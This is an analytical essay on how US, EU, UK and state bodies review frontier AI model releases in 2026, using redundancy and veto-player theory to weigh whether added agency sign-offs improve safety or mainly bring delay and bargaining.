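# How multiple agency sign-offs affect the speed and quality of frontier AI model release decisions

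## Who can stop or delay a frontier model release

A few companies, mainly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general-purpose AI models, and every few months each of them decides whether to release a stronger one. Until 2026 the companies made that decision almost entirely on their own. Government laboratories tested some models by agreement, but officials had no established way to block a release. That began to change in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Mythos had strong hacking abilities. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an essay from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, traces all of the new US policy to that announcement. US officials have since held back models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the European Commission has gained the power to take a model off the European market. Several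 offices now have some say over a release, and they sometimes disagree.

### Frontier models and the stages of a release

A frontier model is, roughly, one of the best general-purpose models of its day. The Center for American Progress uses a similar definition and notes that a model stops being frontier when better ones arrive. Legislators need a fixed threshold, so they use the amount of computation that goes into training. California, New York and Illinois set theirs at 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk" at 10²⁵, according to a client note from the law firm Latham & Watkins, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026).

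The US federal government defines a "covered frontier model" by whether its cyber capabilities pass a classified threshold, rather than by either number. A model can therefore be subject to the EU and California rules but not the federal review. In principle, the reverse could happen if a developer trained a fairly small model to be very good at breaking into computers.

A company releases a model when it lets outsiders use it, and companies increasingly do this in stages. A limited preview is open to a short list of approved users, while anyone can sign up for a general release. A developer can also publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so that others can download it and run their own copies. No later order can recall those copies, so a check before release would seem to matter most for open-weight models. The federal review nevertheless exempted them as of August 2026,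 though Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials had told the industry they were considering including them.

Pre-release review means someone outside the company examines the model before one of these stages. Which stage it comes before matters in practice, as the federal timetable will show.

### Testing, consultation, conditions and vetoes

When people say that an agency "reviews" a model, they may mean any of four different powers. Two of these are testing and consultation, and neither lets the agency stop a release. An agency that tests a model gets access to it, runs evaluations and reports the results, but the company may still launch the next day even if the results are alarming. An agency that is consulted has a right to be heard before someone else decides, but the decision-maker can ignore its advice.

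An agency that sets conditions has more leverage, because it can limit a release to certain customers or require the company to fix a flaw first. If the company accepts such terms in exchange for clearance, the result is a mitigation agreement. A veto is the power to stop the release outright. When a launch requires an agency's approval, that approval is a sign-off, the agency is a veto player, and the stage at which it can refuse is a veto point.

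A good way to tell these powers apart is to look at the default outcome, meaning what happens if the agency does nothing. If the law requires a sign-off, the company can't release the model until the agency acts, so a slow agency delays the release. If the agency can only step in afterwards, the company can release the model without waiting for it. The table shows the default outcome for the bodies that mattered in December 2026.

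| Body | What it can do | When it acts | If it does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Release, hold back or withdraw its model | Before and after release | The model stays in-house |
| NSA Director | Decide which models count as covered | Before | The model goes out as uncovered |
| Treasury, War and Homeland Security | Design the federal review process | Before | On paper, release goes ahead |
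| National Cyber Director, science adviser, Commerce's standards institute | Advise on the process | Before | Release goes ahead |
| CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre | Test by agreement | Before and after | Release goes ahead |
| Bureau of Industry and Security, also in Commerce | Require a licence for foreign access | Either; in June 2026, after | Without a letter, release goes ahead. After a letter, foreign access stays illegal |
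| European Commission | Evaluate, demand changes, restrict or withdraw, fine | After the model enters the EU market | The model stays on sale |
| UK AI Security Institute | Test by agreement | Before and after | Release goes ahead |
| California | Enforce disclosure duties with fines | At release and after | Release goes ahead |

Of the parties in these rows, only the developer and, once it has sent a letter, the export bureau can keep a model off the market by doing nothing.

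### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. Most disputes about American model review depend on the wording of Section 3, which is little more than a page long.

Trump put three departments in charge of designing the process: the Treasury, the Department of Defense (also called the War Department) through the National Security Agency, and Homeland Security through its cyber defence agency, CISA. He told them to consult the president's science adviser, the White House chief of staff (through the National Cyber Director) and the Commerce Department (through the National Institute of Standards and Technology). They had 60 days, until 1 August.

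CISA helps design a classified benchmarking process that measures how good a model is at cyber operations, but the Director of the NSA decides whether a given model is covered. The Director must consult the cyber director, the science adviser and the head of CISA. The law firm Ropes & Gray noted that this role went to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian standards body. It also noted that, because the process is secret, a developer may not know beforehand whether its model meets the threshold, and the public cannot comment on the criteria. It added that foreign developers may hesitate to give a model to an American signals-intelligence agency.

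The other task was to create a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality and intellectual property. The developer can also work with the government to choose "trusted partners", the organisations that get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen their own defences.

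Latham & Watkins notes that the 30 days are counted back from the planned release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release. If a company plans a limited preview on 1 September and a general release on 1 October, government access could begin on 2 August, 60 days before the public launch. The order caps access at 30 days but sets no deadline for the agencies to give the company an answer. It also has no rule for settling disagreements between agencies and no provision for what happens on day 31 if the testers have found a problem.

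As written, the order makes release the default outcome. Section 3(c) bars reading the section as authority for "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The White House made the same point on social media: "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Just Security, a law and policy journal, gave the disclaimer less weight, arguing that Trump could not lawfully have imposed a permit system without authority from an existing statute or a new one from Congress.

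Section 3(c), however, limits only what officials may do under section 3. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws and denies companies any right to enforce the order in court. A developer that hands over its model for the full 30 days still has no guarantee that another part of the government won't interfere with the launch.

### How the review works in practice

The departments finished the framework around the deadline, but the White House declined to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. The order classifies the benchmarks and the coverage threshold but not the framework, as Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) noted, so the White House chose to keep it private. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies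 at the White House meeting on 4 August, and Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that those who attended agreed to the arrangement. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Outsiders therefore cannot see any deadline or tie-breaking rule that the departments may have added to the order.

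Reporting on the reviews differs somewhat from the order. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that officials manage the reviews within the Commerce Department, which the order lists only among the offices to consult, and that they had already reviewed leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The NSA also has a key role, and its deputy director has said that the agency wants access to "all" models, according to *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) had warned in July that the order left the technical roles and the resources for them unclear. It also said that dangerous models could be missed if a major developer declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow, or the review was too short.

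The Commerce Department had a testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), before it had the order. CAISI signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. By May 2026 it had renegotiated those and added agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported. The agreements provide for evaluation before deployment, and the 2024 ones also provide for access after deployment. None of them gives CAISI a veto over releases. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* stresses another weakness, that Congress has never written CAISI's duties into law.

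The centre is also small. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, and said it had no permanent head. In the autumn the government renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, CAISSI. Around the same time, according to two former officials who spoke anonymously, its staff were asked to report informally to a White House office. If that is right, the office that produces the test results has moved closer to the people who decide what to do about them. Some critics fear that findings will be altered or muted, while others expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money.

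Some influence has no legal basis. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Amazon took its safety concerns about Anthropic to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who is not directly in charge of AI testing. A chart of legal powers would show neither this influence nor the split Curi describes among officials. Some, including Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, have encouraged some oversight, while others, such as David Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael, worry about slowing the companies down.

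### The Commerce Department's export-control power

The US government's strongest power to stop a release comes from a separate body of law, the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what US companies may send abroad. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security administers these rules and can send a company an "is informed" letter, a confidential written notice that it now needs a licence for a particular export. On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed his order, Commerce used such a letter to bar foreign nationals everywhere from Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In response, Anthropic withdrew both models from all users, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. These dates are from the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*.

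Before the letter, the company may serve anyone unless somebody stops it, but the licence requirement bars it from serving foreign nationals until the bureau grants a licence. The bureau can therefore refuse simply by not answering. Commerce sent this letter three days after Fable 5's public release, but the mechanism isn't limited to models already on sale.

It is doubtful that the power reaches a chatbot. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the problems. Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by a set of countries that includes Russia and China, then applied it to every foreign national without naming any such use. The larger problem is whether using Fable counts as an "export". The regulations treat the release of technology or source code to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's home country, a "deemed export". But Fable's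 users receive answers to their prompts and never the model's weights or code. The bureau explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not alone count as release, and it has classed cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

Commerce's best reply is probably that access slowly transfers the technology through distillation, in which a rival sends a model enormous numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The essay responds with a similar case. The regulations leave the version of a program that a computer runs out of the definition of a deemed export, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it.

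Other legal routes look no better. The Treasury's sanctions power covers some cloud services, but Congress has barred its use against "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers. The essay describes the letter's legal backing as "novel and uncertain", and the objections look strong. They helped Anthropic little in June, because a company that receives such a letter has to comply before contesting it.

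### Europe, Britain and the American states

The European Commission has the broadest written powers of any body in the table. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* These powers apply once a model is on the market. The AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks once a model reaches the 10²⁵ threshold, which may well happen before launch. In the terms used above, the Commission can test, set conditions and stop, but the developer can release the model without waiting for its approval.

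Britain has chosen only to test models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, examines models that companies agree to share, often before release, but it cannot hold a model back. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, which the institute published in December 2026, includes results from a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. The institute's influence depends on developers taking its findings seriously and continuing to give it access. The US government may now have some control over that access. When the American framework was finished, Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner.

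Judging by California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, American states regulate mostly by disclosure. A developer must publish a report on a new frontier model by the time it deploys the model, and must tell the state about serious safety incidents. The attorney general can seek fines for violations, but no state official has to approve a launch. Even these duties face federal resistance. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, Trump set up a task force in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court. A draft bill in Congress would also temporarily suspend some of those laws.

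### The developer's own decision, and pressure on it

Developers must approve their own releases, and they sometimes choose to restrict them. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected institutions so that they could prepare for models of that strength, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos*. OpenAI uses its own written risk thresholds. In June, it launched GPT-5.6 Sol as a limited preview at the government's request, but said the model had not crossed the "Cyber Critical" threshold in its framework (Fortune, 2026). The officials and OpenAI evidently used different thresholds, and OpenAI limited the release without a formal order.

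That episode is the main evidence for the view that review is voluntary only in name. The Center for American Progress argues that the individual steps together amount to a licensing regime, though none created one alone, because every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) similarly calls the testing programme a de facto involuntary preapproval regime. Ropes & Gray had made a milder prediction, that a voluntary scheme with wide participation would become an expected standard.

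The evidence that an official's request works almost as a veto is good but incomplete. OpenAI had been working with the administration on the GPT-5.6 release since before the letter to Anthropic, according to a source cited in Axios's *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), so fear of the same treatment cannot explain all of its cooperation. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the limited launch as "bad news" and said the company had planned an open one. In dropping that plan at an official's request, OpenAI treated the request as something close to a veto, whatever section 3(c) provides.

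### Would another sign-off help?

More bodies may gain the power to stop or delay a release. Trump's new "super intelligence" task force has 120 days to advise him, and its co-chair, Scott Kupor, told Curi that one outcome may be to divide AI regulation among several federal agencies. If each agency had to sign off on a launch, developers would need several federal approvals, whereas they now formally need none.

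Requiring another agency's sign-off may prevent a false approval, the release of a dangerous model. An agency that knows about hospitals or power grids, for example, may catch a danger that the NSA's cyber benchmarks were never meant to find. But each new veto player can also commit a false refusal and hold back a safe model. It can get the result it wants by delaying until the default outcome takes effect, or withhold approval to win concessions that have little to do with safety. Another sign-off may therefore improve the judgment about a model, or it may mainly slow the decision and open it to bargaining.

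## The case for several independent approvals

Any single reviewer will sometimes pass a dangerous model, and additional reviewers working separately may catch what the first one missed. Engineers have long used this idea to make machines safer, and political scientists have borrowed it to defend overlapping government agencies. The argument for extra sign-offs is strong if the reviewers make different mistakes and if releasing a dangerous model would do far more harm than holding back a safe one.

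### Redundancy in government

The political scientist Martin Landau opened *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) with a flight that had a rudder problem. The pilot compensated with other features of the aircraft and landed safely. Landau concluded that airliners are reliable because they are "very redundant", with more ways to do each job than they normally need.

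Many public administrators instead wanted a government with one office per task and no overlap. Landau thought this would work only if every office were perfect. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) quotes the mathematical part of the argument, which rests on a result by John von Neumann. By adding enough spare parts, an engineer can build a system more reliable than any of its components, and the chance of failure falls exponentially with the number of spares. The political scientist Jonathan Bendor later illustrated this with car brakes, in a passage that Farnam Street quotes. If a car has two separate brake circuits and each fails one time in ten, both fail together one time in a hundred. With three circuits, all three would fail together one time in a thousand.

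Overlap also helps people notice mistakes. Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) quotes Landau's claim that nobody could detect error in an organisation with only the minimum number of parts. For example, the Pentagon paid an average of over $400 million per rocket launch, and only learned that a launch could cost under $100 million when SpaceX built a competing rocket. If the NSA alone decides which models are dangerous, and its test is secret, an error in the test could similarly go unnoticed until somebody misused a model.

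Any one sign-off can stop a release, just as any one brake circuit can stop a car. But a safe model needs every reviewer's approval, so for its developer each sign-off is one more step that can go wrong. Acquisition Talk calculates that a production line with 100 steps, each working 99% of the time, works only 36.6% of the time. Landau's argument is about the failure to stop something dangerous, and mostly leaves out the risk of holding up a safe model.

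### What each extra reviewer gains and costs

The economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, modeled the costs of two errors people sometimes make when judging projects: accepting bad ones and rejecting good ones. They compared a hierarchy, where a project goes ahead only if every level approves it, with a polyarchy, where one approval is enough. A rule that several agencies must all sign off is a hierarchy in this sense, even if the agencies are equal in rank.

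Suppose, for illustration, that each reviewer wrongly passes a dangerous model 30% of the time and wrongly objects to a safe one 10% of the time. If three reviewers judge independently, the chance that they all pass a dangerous model is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. The chance that they all approve a safe model is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, so they hold back about 27% of safe models. The last two columns of the table assume that the reviewers give one shared verdict half the time and judge independently the other half.

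| Reviewers who must all approve | False approvals, independent | False refusals, independent | False approvals, half shared | False refusals, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 9% | 19% | 19.5% | 14.5% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 27% | 16.4% | 18.6% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 41% | 15.1% | 25.5% |

If one approval out of three were enough, the same reviewers would let through 66% of dangerous models and hold back only 0.1% of safe ones. This is roughly what would happen if a developer could go from agency to agency until one approved the model.

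Whether another reviewer is worth adding depends on the stakes. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, measure these as β = (1 − α)z₂ / (αz₁), where α is the share of projects that are good, z₂ is the loss from accepting a bad one and z₁ is the gain from accepting a good one. For the reviewers above, adding a third cuts false approvals by 6.3 percentage points and raises false refusals by 8.1 points. If review itself costs nothing, the third reviewer is worth having when β is above 8.1/6.3, or about 1.3. The threshold is 0.43 for the second reviewer, 3.9 for the fourth and 11.6 for the fifth. It triples each time because each reviewer is three times as likely to pass a safe model as a dangerous one.

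Suppose that one frontier model in twenty is dangerous. A third reviewer is then worth adding if releasing a dangerous model does at least 24 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. For a fifth reviewer, the figure is 220 times. These thresholds are high for most products, but perhaps not for a model that attackers could use to freeze payment networks or shut down hospitals, dangers that the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) describes. They are also easier to meet if wrongly blocking a safe model only delays its release by a few weeks. Several reviewers can therefore be justified for extreme risks, even though they hold back a large share of safe models.

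Review takes effort, though, and most of it goes into safe models. If reviewers look at a model in turn and stop at the first refusal, a dangerous model gets 1.4 reviews on average and a safe one 2.7. Sah and Stiglitz show that the best number of review levels falls as the cost of each review rises. *Fallibility in Human Organizations* (Sah, 1991) makes a similar point about the engineers' theorem that unreliable parts can form a completely reliable system. The theorem requires an infinite number of parts, and therefore an infinite cost.

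The model also leaves out much of what happens between agencies. Its reviewers can only say yes or no, and they differ only in judgment, whereas real agencies also differ in their objectives.

### Reviewers who make the same mistake

Von Neumann's result and the figures for independent reviewers depend on reviewers making their errors independently. When three reviewers share a verdict half the time, they let through 16.4% of dangerous models, about six times as many as three independent reviewers do. Adding reviewers would hardly help, because the shared verdicts alone let through 15% of dangerous models, however many agencies sign.

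Engineers call this a common cause failure. Jones (2025), in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a presentation from NASA's Ames Research Center, puts such failures at about a tenth of all failures and notes that redundancy cannot reduce the total below the number of common cause failures. He concludes that adding more than two or three identical units usually gains little. The reviewers in the table would do better if they shared a verdict only a tenth of the time, with three together passing 5.4% of dangerous models and five passing 3.2%.

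Shared verdicts also make false refusals rarer, so the harm from an extra reviewer falls by half along with the gain, and the threshold for β stays the same. But the extra reviewer still takes the same time and money, so adding an agency that mostly repeats the others' verdict is a poor use of both, even when the stakes are high.

Jones recommends using components that differ in technology and manufacturer and don't share controls, power or location. For model review, that would mean agencies running different tests with different staff, and judging the results before seeing each other's conclusions. If the Treasury, the NSA and Homeland Security all read the same test report from the Commerce Department's testing centre, their three approvals may provide little more assurance than one. How much the evidence can differ in practice depends on what testers can do in a month.

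The extra reviewer also has to be competent. Suppose that two of the reviewers above already check each model, and a third, with no relevant knowledge, objects to one model in ten at random. False approvals fall only from 9% to 8.1%, but false refusals rise from 19% to 27%, as much as they would with a competent third reviewer. The Brennan Center reports that the Trump administration has cut a third of the staff at Homeland Security's CISA and forced out nearly all of its senior career officials. It also argues that the Treasury lacks the expertise to lead on AI risks beyond banking. If these assessments are right, the agencies named in the order may be less useful as separate checks than one would expect from their number.

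### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986 because an O-ring, a rubber seal in one of its booster rockets, failed. Deciding whether to launch a shuttle is much like deciding whether to release a model, since officials can err by launching an unsafe craft or grounding a safe one.

In *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (1993), Heimann examined how far the loss resulted from the way NASA was organised. He extended Landau's theory of redundancy to cover both kinds of error and used it to study the agency before and after the accident. A sign-off structure that protects well against one error can be weak against the other, so an agency's reliability should be judged separately for each. In *Acceptable Risks* (1997), Heimann extended the comparison to the Food and Drug Administration. Politicians told both agencies not to hold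 up a valuable technology, but also had little tolerance for accidents.

Landau and Chisholm (1988) argued in *The Arrogance of Optimism* that when NASA turned to efficiency as its standard, it "virtually guaranteed the destruction of Challenger". They reasoned that a lean organisation has no spare parts, so one failure can bring down the whole. They contrasted this with the Boeing 747, which has three inertial navigation systems, and two human pilots plus an automatic one. Their account is plausible, but one accident is too little evidence for "virtually guaranteed".

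The Challenger launch also shows why the number of approvals can be misleading. NASA had several levels of review before each flight. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the officials who made the final decision did not know that the contractor's engineers had at first advised against launching in such cold weather. Managers lower down had settled the matter and sent up a recommendation to launch. The higher levels approved that recommendation, so their approvals were far from independent of the lower managers' judgment.

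As a remedy for this, Landau and Chisholm proposed that organisations borrow "fault analysis" from engineering. Experts with no stake in a plan look for ways it could fail that the people in charge have overlooked, and work out how bad each failure would be. Managers can then add backups only where a flaw could destroy the programme. This is a narrower argument for redundancy than the general call for more sign-offs. It would require a second approval only where a single error could be catastrophic, such as on a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons.

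### When reviewers rely on each other

Unlike brake circuits, people know when they have backups, which can change how they behave. After the September 2001 attacks, many experts called for more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan warned that extra guards could make the sites less secure for three reasons. Common-mode errors occur when one added part damages the whole, such as an extra engine that explodes and brings down the aircraft or an extra guard who turns out to be an infiltrator. Institutional Investor's *Fail Safe Operations Failing to Be Safe* describes both examples. Social shirking occurs when each guard does less because others are on duty. Overcompensation occurs when people who feel well protected take more risks.

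Every agency that gets early access to a model is another place a spy could steal it from. Officials who know that the NSA is testing a model may read their own results less carefully, and developers might cut back their own safety testing if they expect several agencies to check the model.

*A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Ting, 2003) brought shirking into the theory of government, where earlier work had treated each agency's behaviour as fixed. In its model, a political principal, such as a president, decides how many agencies to give a task, and the agencies then choose their own effort or policy. An agency that works hard bears the full burden of the effort, while all of them benefit when a mistake is found, so each is tempted to leave the work to the others. Law & Liberty's *Too Many Steps of Review?* describes the same problem in a legislature with several veto players.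 Each checks some bills closely and not others, so occasionally a bill gets through that none of them has examined, and the result can be worse than with a single decision-maker.

How much harm this does depends on how much each reviewer slackens. *Redundancy and Reliability*, a formal paper, gives the condition under which extra reviewers still help, and simple algebra explains it. Let p be each reviewer's chance of missing a danger, n the number of reviewers, D the damage if they all miss it, and m(p) the extra effort needed to reduce p slightly. One reviewer's care matters only when all the others fail, which happens with probability pⁿ⁻¹, so each takes care up to the point where D × pⁿ⁻¹ = m(p). Multiplying both sides by p and dividing by D gives the chance that everyone fails, pⁿ = p × m(p) / D. As n grows, each reviewer takes less care, so p rises. The system still improves if m(p)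 falls proportionally faster than p rises, and gets worse if m(p) falls more slowly. Extra reviewers therefore help when relaxing slightly makes further care much easier, because each reviewer then relaxes only a little.

Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security expert, replied that Sagan had shown a possibility without showing how likely it was. Bunn's *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) restates Sagan's example, in which a lone guard is 75% effective and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Total protection peaks at 84% with two guards and falls to zero with six. If each additional guard instead lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current level, protection rises to about 92% and then declines only slowly. With a 5% reduction, it approaches 100%. Bunn thinks the percentage-point version is less plausible because many sites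 around the world use large guard forces, and the people who run them evidently don't believe that individual effectiveness drops to zero after a handful of guards.

The table shows how often a dangerous model gets past the reviewers above under these assumptions, when each starts with a 70% chance of catching it.

| Reviewers | No slackening | Each loses 5% per added colleague | Each loses 15% per added colleague | Each loses 15 points per added colleague |
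|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 11% | 16% | 20% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 5% | 12% | 22% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 1.5% | 10% | 59% |

A second reviewer helps under every assumption here, and a third helps under all but the harshest. Whether more than three help depends on how people behave.

Bunn also points out that adding guards can make each one more effective. Outnumbered guards at some American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack, but a larger force might fight. Having more guards also makes it possible to require two people for every sensitive task, which limits what an infiltrator can do. Similarly, an official who opposes a launch that the White House wants may be less likely to give in if a colleague in another department has found the same flaw.

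Other responses disagree about how well the analogy fits. Ghaffarzadegan's (2008) simulation in *How a System Backfires* supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including common-mode error. In *Redundancy and nuclear security*, Apostolakis (2004) argued that redundancy in Sagan's sense has little relevance to nuclear security and preferred to start by analyzing the risks.

Sign-offs have an advantage over guard patrols because each one identifies who gave it. If a model later causes harm, investigators can ask each agency what it checked. The secrecy of the American framework weakens this advantage, since outsiders cannot tell who approved what. Measuring performance in exercises, as Bunn suggests, would help. American nuclear sites undergo mock attacks, and officials could similarly give each reviewing agency a model with a known dangerous ability and see which agencies find it.

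### Concentrated authority

Another argument for requiring several approvals is that a single official with the power to decide may abuse it, or may make a mistake that nobody else can correct.

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA Director both sets the standard for covered frontier models and decides which models meet it, with no outside validation and nobody in a position to catch errors. Other departments help design the benchmark, so Liu overstates the Director's control over it, but the objection does apply to the final decision on each model.

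Liu proposes that the Pentagon bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory or Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as third-party assessors. These centres already work on AI and cybersecurity for the government. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Liu accepts that this would add time, but thinks the delay would be manageable because the centres already have secure facilities and technical staff. Federal agencies would make the final decision, so the assessors would have no veto. They would be independent of the developers, but less so of the agencies that fund them, and could miss the same problems as the NSA.

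The Center for American Progress objects to any president having sole control over access to models. It concedes that the action against Anthropic's Mythos may have been legitimate, and that the executive branch may need a temporary power to restrict a model. But it warns that a president with sole control could, for example, secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and deny it to the Democrats. A president could also hold back one company's model while letting through a model from a competitor in which the president's family had invested.

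Extra sign-offs would help with only some of this. A corrupt president who wanted a favoured company's dangerous model released would need every approver to go along. But punishing a company would take only one compliant agency to refuse approval, so each added approver would make it easier. This is probably why the Center's remedies are disclosure, access to the courts and a possible override by Congress. These would let somebody reverse an improper refusal, which another approver could not do.

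Lobbying raises a similar problem. According to the Brennan Center, the investor David Sacks left his White House post in March 2026 but still helped persuade Trump to delay the order in May. Sacks dropped his opposition once the review period went from 90 days to 30. A developer who needs approval from one person, or from several who answer to that person, can lobby that person in the same way.

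The president can remove the heads of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security departments and the NSA. In a dispute over a politically important launch, their approvals may therefore be closer to one shared decision than to four independent ones. The Brennan Center notes that only Congress can create and fund an independent authority to test advanced models and perhaps license them. Such a body would be more likely than another department to refuse a model that the White House wanted released if it had secure funding and leaders the president could not easily dismiss.

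## The case that more approvals mainly bring delay and bargaining

The brake circuits in the engineers' argument all do the same job, but agencies differ in what they want as well as in what they notice. A trade official, a bank regulator and an intelligence chief could agree on every fact in a test report and still want different things done with the model. If all of them must sign, the terms of the release may depend more on which agency is hardest to please than on how dangerous the model is. Political scientists have a theory of how such groups decide, and economists have a related theory of what people demand in return for their consent.

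### Veto players and the winset

In *Decision Making in Political Systems*, the political scientist George Tsebelis (1995) counted each country's veto players to compare how easily countries change their policies. By his account in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (2000), a new Greek law needs only the parliament, while an American one normally needs the House, the Senate and the president. He expected change to be harder where there are more veto players, where their views are further apart, and where each is more united internally. A divided body is easier to win over because any of several factions might carry the vote.

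Each player has an ideal point, the policy it would choose if deciding alone, and prefers options closer to that point. The winset of the status quo contains the policies that every player prefers to the status quo. Tsebelis concedes in a footnote to *Veto Players* (2002) that "winset of the default outcome" would be more exact. When a permit is required, the default is usually that none is issued.

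A scale from 0 to 10 can represent the possible terms of a model's release. At 0 anyone can use the model without restriction, and at 10 the company may not release it. Filters, identity checks and limited previews lie in between. In this example, a commerce agency prefers 3, a finance agency prefers 5, and the model stays unreleased unless both sign off.

The commerce agency's ideal point is 3 and no release is at 10, so it prefers any point on the scale below 10 to no release. The finance agency's ideal point is 5, so it would also accept anything between 0 and 10. The agencies disagree about the best terms, but neither has a reason to block a deal.

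If an intelligence agency with an ideal of 8 must also sign off, only outcomes between 6 and 10 remain possible. Its ideal is 2 points from no release, so it would rather keep the model off the market than accept terms below 6. The company must therefore accept at least 6, even though two of the three agencies wanted terms of 5 or looser and nobody has learned anything new about the model.

The new agency's strictness matters more than the increase from two agencies to three. An agency with an ideal point of 7 would have accepted anything above 4, while one with an ideal point of 9 would have accepted nothing below 8. Each point that the new agency's ideal moves towards no release shrinks the winset by two points.

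A new veto player whose views lie between those of the existing players has no effect on what can pass, which Tsebelis calls absorption. For example, an agency at 4 would accept the whole scale, as its neighbours at 3 and 5 do.

The rule also holds when agencies care about several issues. Suppose three agencies differ over both cyber safeguards and foreign access, so that their ideal points form a triangle on a graph of the two issues. For any proposal that all three prefer to the default, a straight line separates the points nearer the proposal from those nearer the default. All three corners lie on the proposal's side, so the whole triangle does too. A fourth agency whose ideal point is inside the triangle must therefore also prefer the proposal.

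Tsebelis warns that counting veto players can mislead, because many of them may add no constraint beyond those the others already impose. In France, the president's signature on government decrees matters little when the president and the parliamentary majority are on the same side. When President François Mitterrand, a Socialist, faced a right-wing majority, he refused to sign its decrees, and it passed the same measures as ordinary laws instead. If the heads of several American departments all share the president's view of a model, requiring their signatures should do little to change the terms of its release.

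The winset does not determine which of its points the players will choose. If one player makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, it can pick the point in the winset it likes best. A developer that wanted no restrictions and wrote its own application could get terms close to 0 from the commerce and finance agencies. Once the intelligence agency has a veto, the best terms the developer can get are about 6. If the intelligence agency writes the terms, it can propose 8, and the others will accept because they prefer that to no release.

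This assumes that the proposer knows what the others will accept. *Executive Veto Power and Constitutional Design* (Miller, 2017) compares legislatures that look ahead with legislatures that pass the bill they like best. A legislature that doesn't look ahead may provoke a veto even when some compromise would have suited both sides better than the old law. In the release example, the intelligence agency would refuse a developer that applied for terms of 3, although everyone would have preferred 7 to no release. The secrecy of the American coverage threshold makes this mistake more likely.

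### Waiting for the last signature

The winset does not account for time, so delay has to be calculated separately. Suppose that the agencies' reviews are independent and that their lengths follow an exponential distribution with an average of 10 days. Under that distribution, a review that has already run for a week has the same expected time remaining as one that has just begun.

If three agencies start on the same day, on average the first finishes after 10/3, or about 3.3, days, the second 5 days later, and the third 10 days after that, for a total of about 18 days. For five agencies, the average total is 10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5), or about 23 days. If each agency waits for the one before it, the average is 30 days for three agencies and 50 for five.

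The table also gives the chance that the whole process lasts longer than 30 days, the limit on government access in the American order.

| Agencies | In parallel: average days | In parallel: chance of passing 30 days | In sequence: average days | In sequence: chance of passing 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5% | 10 | 5% |
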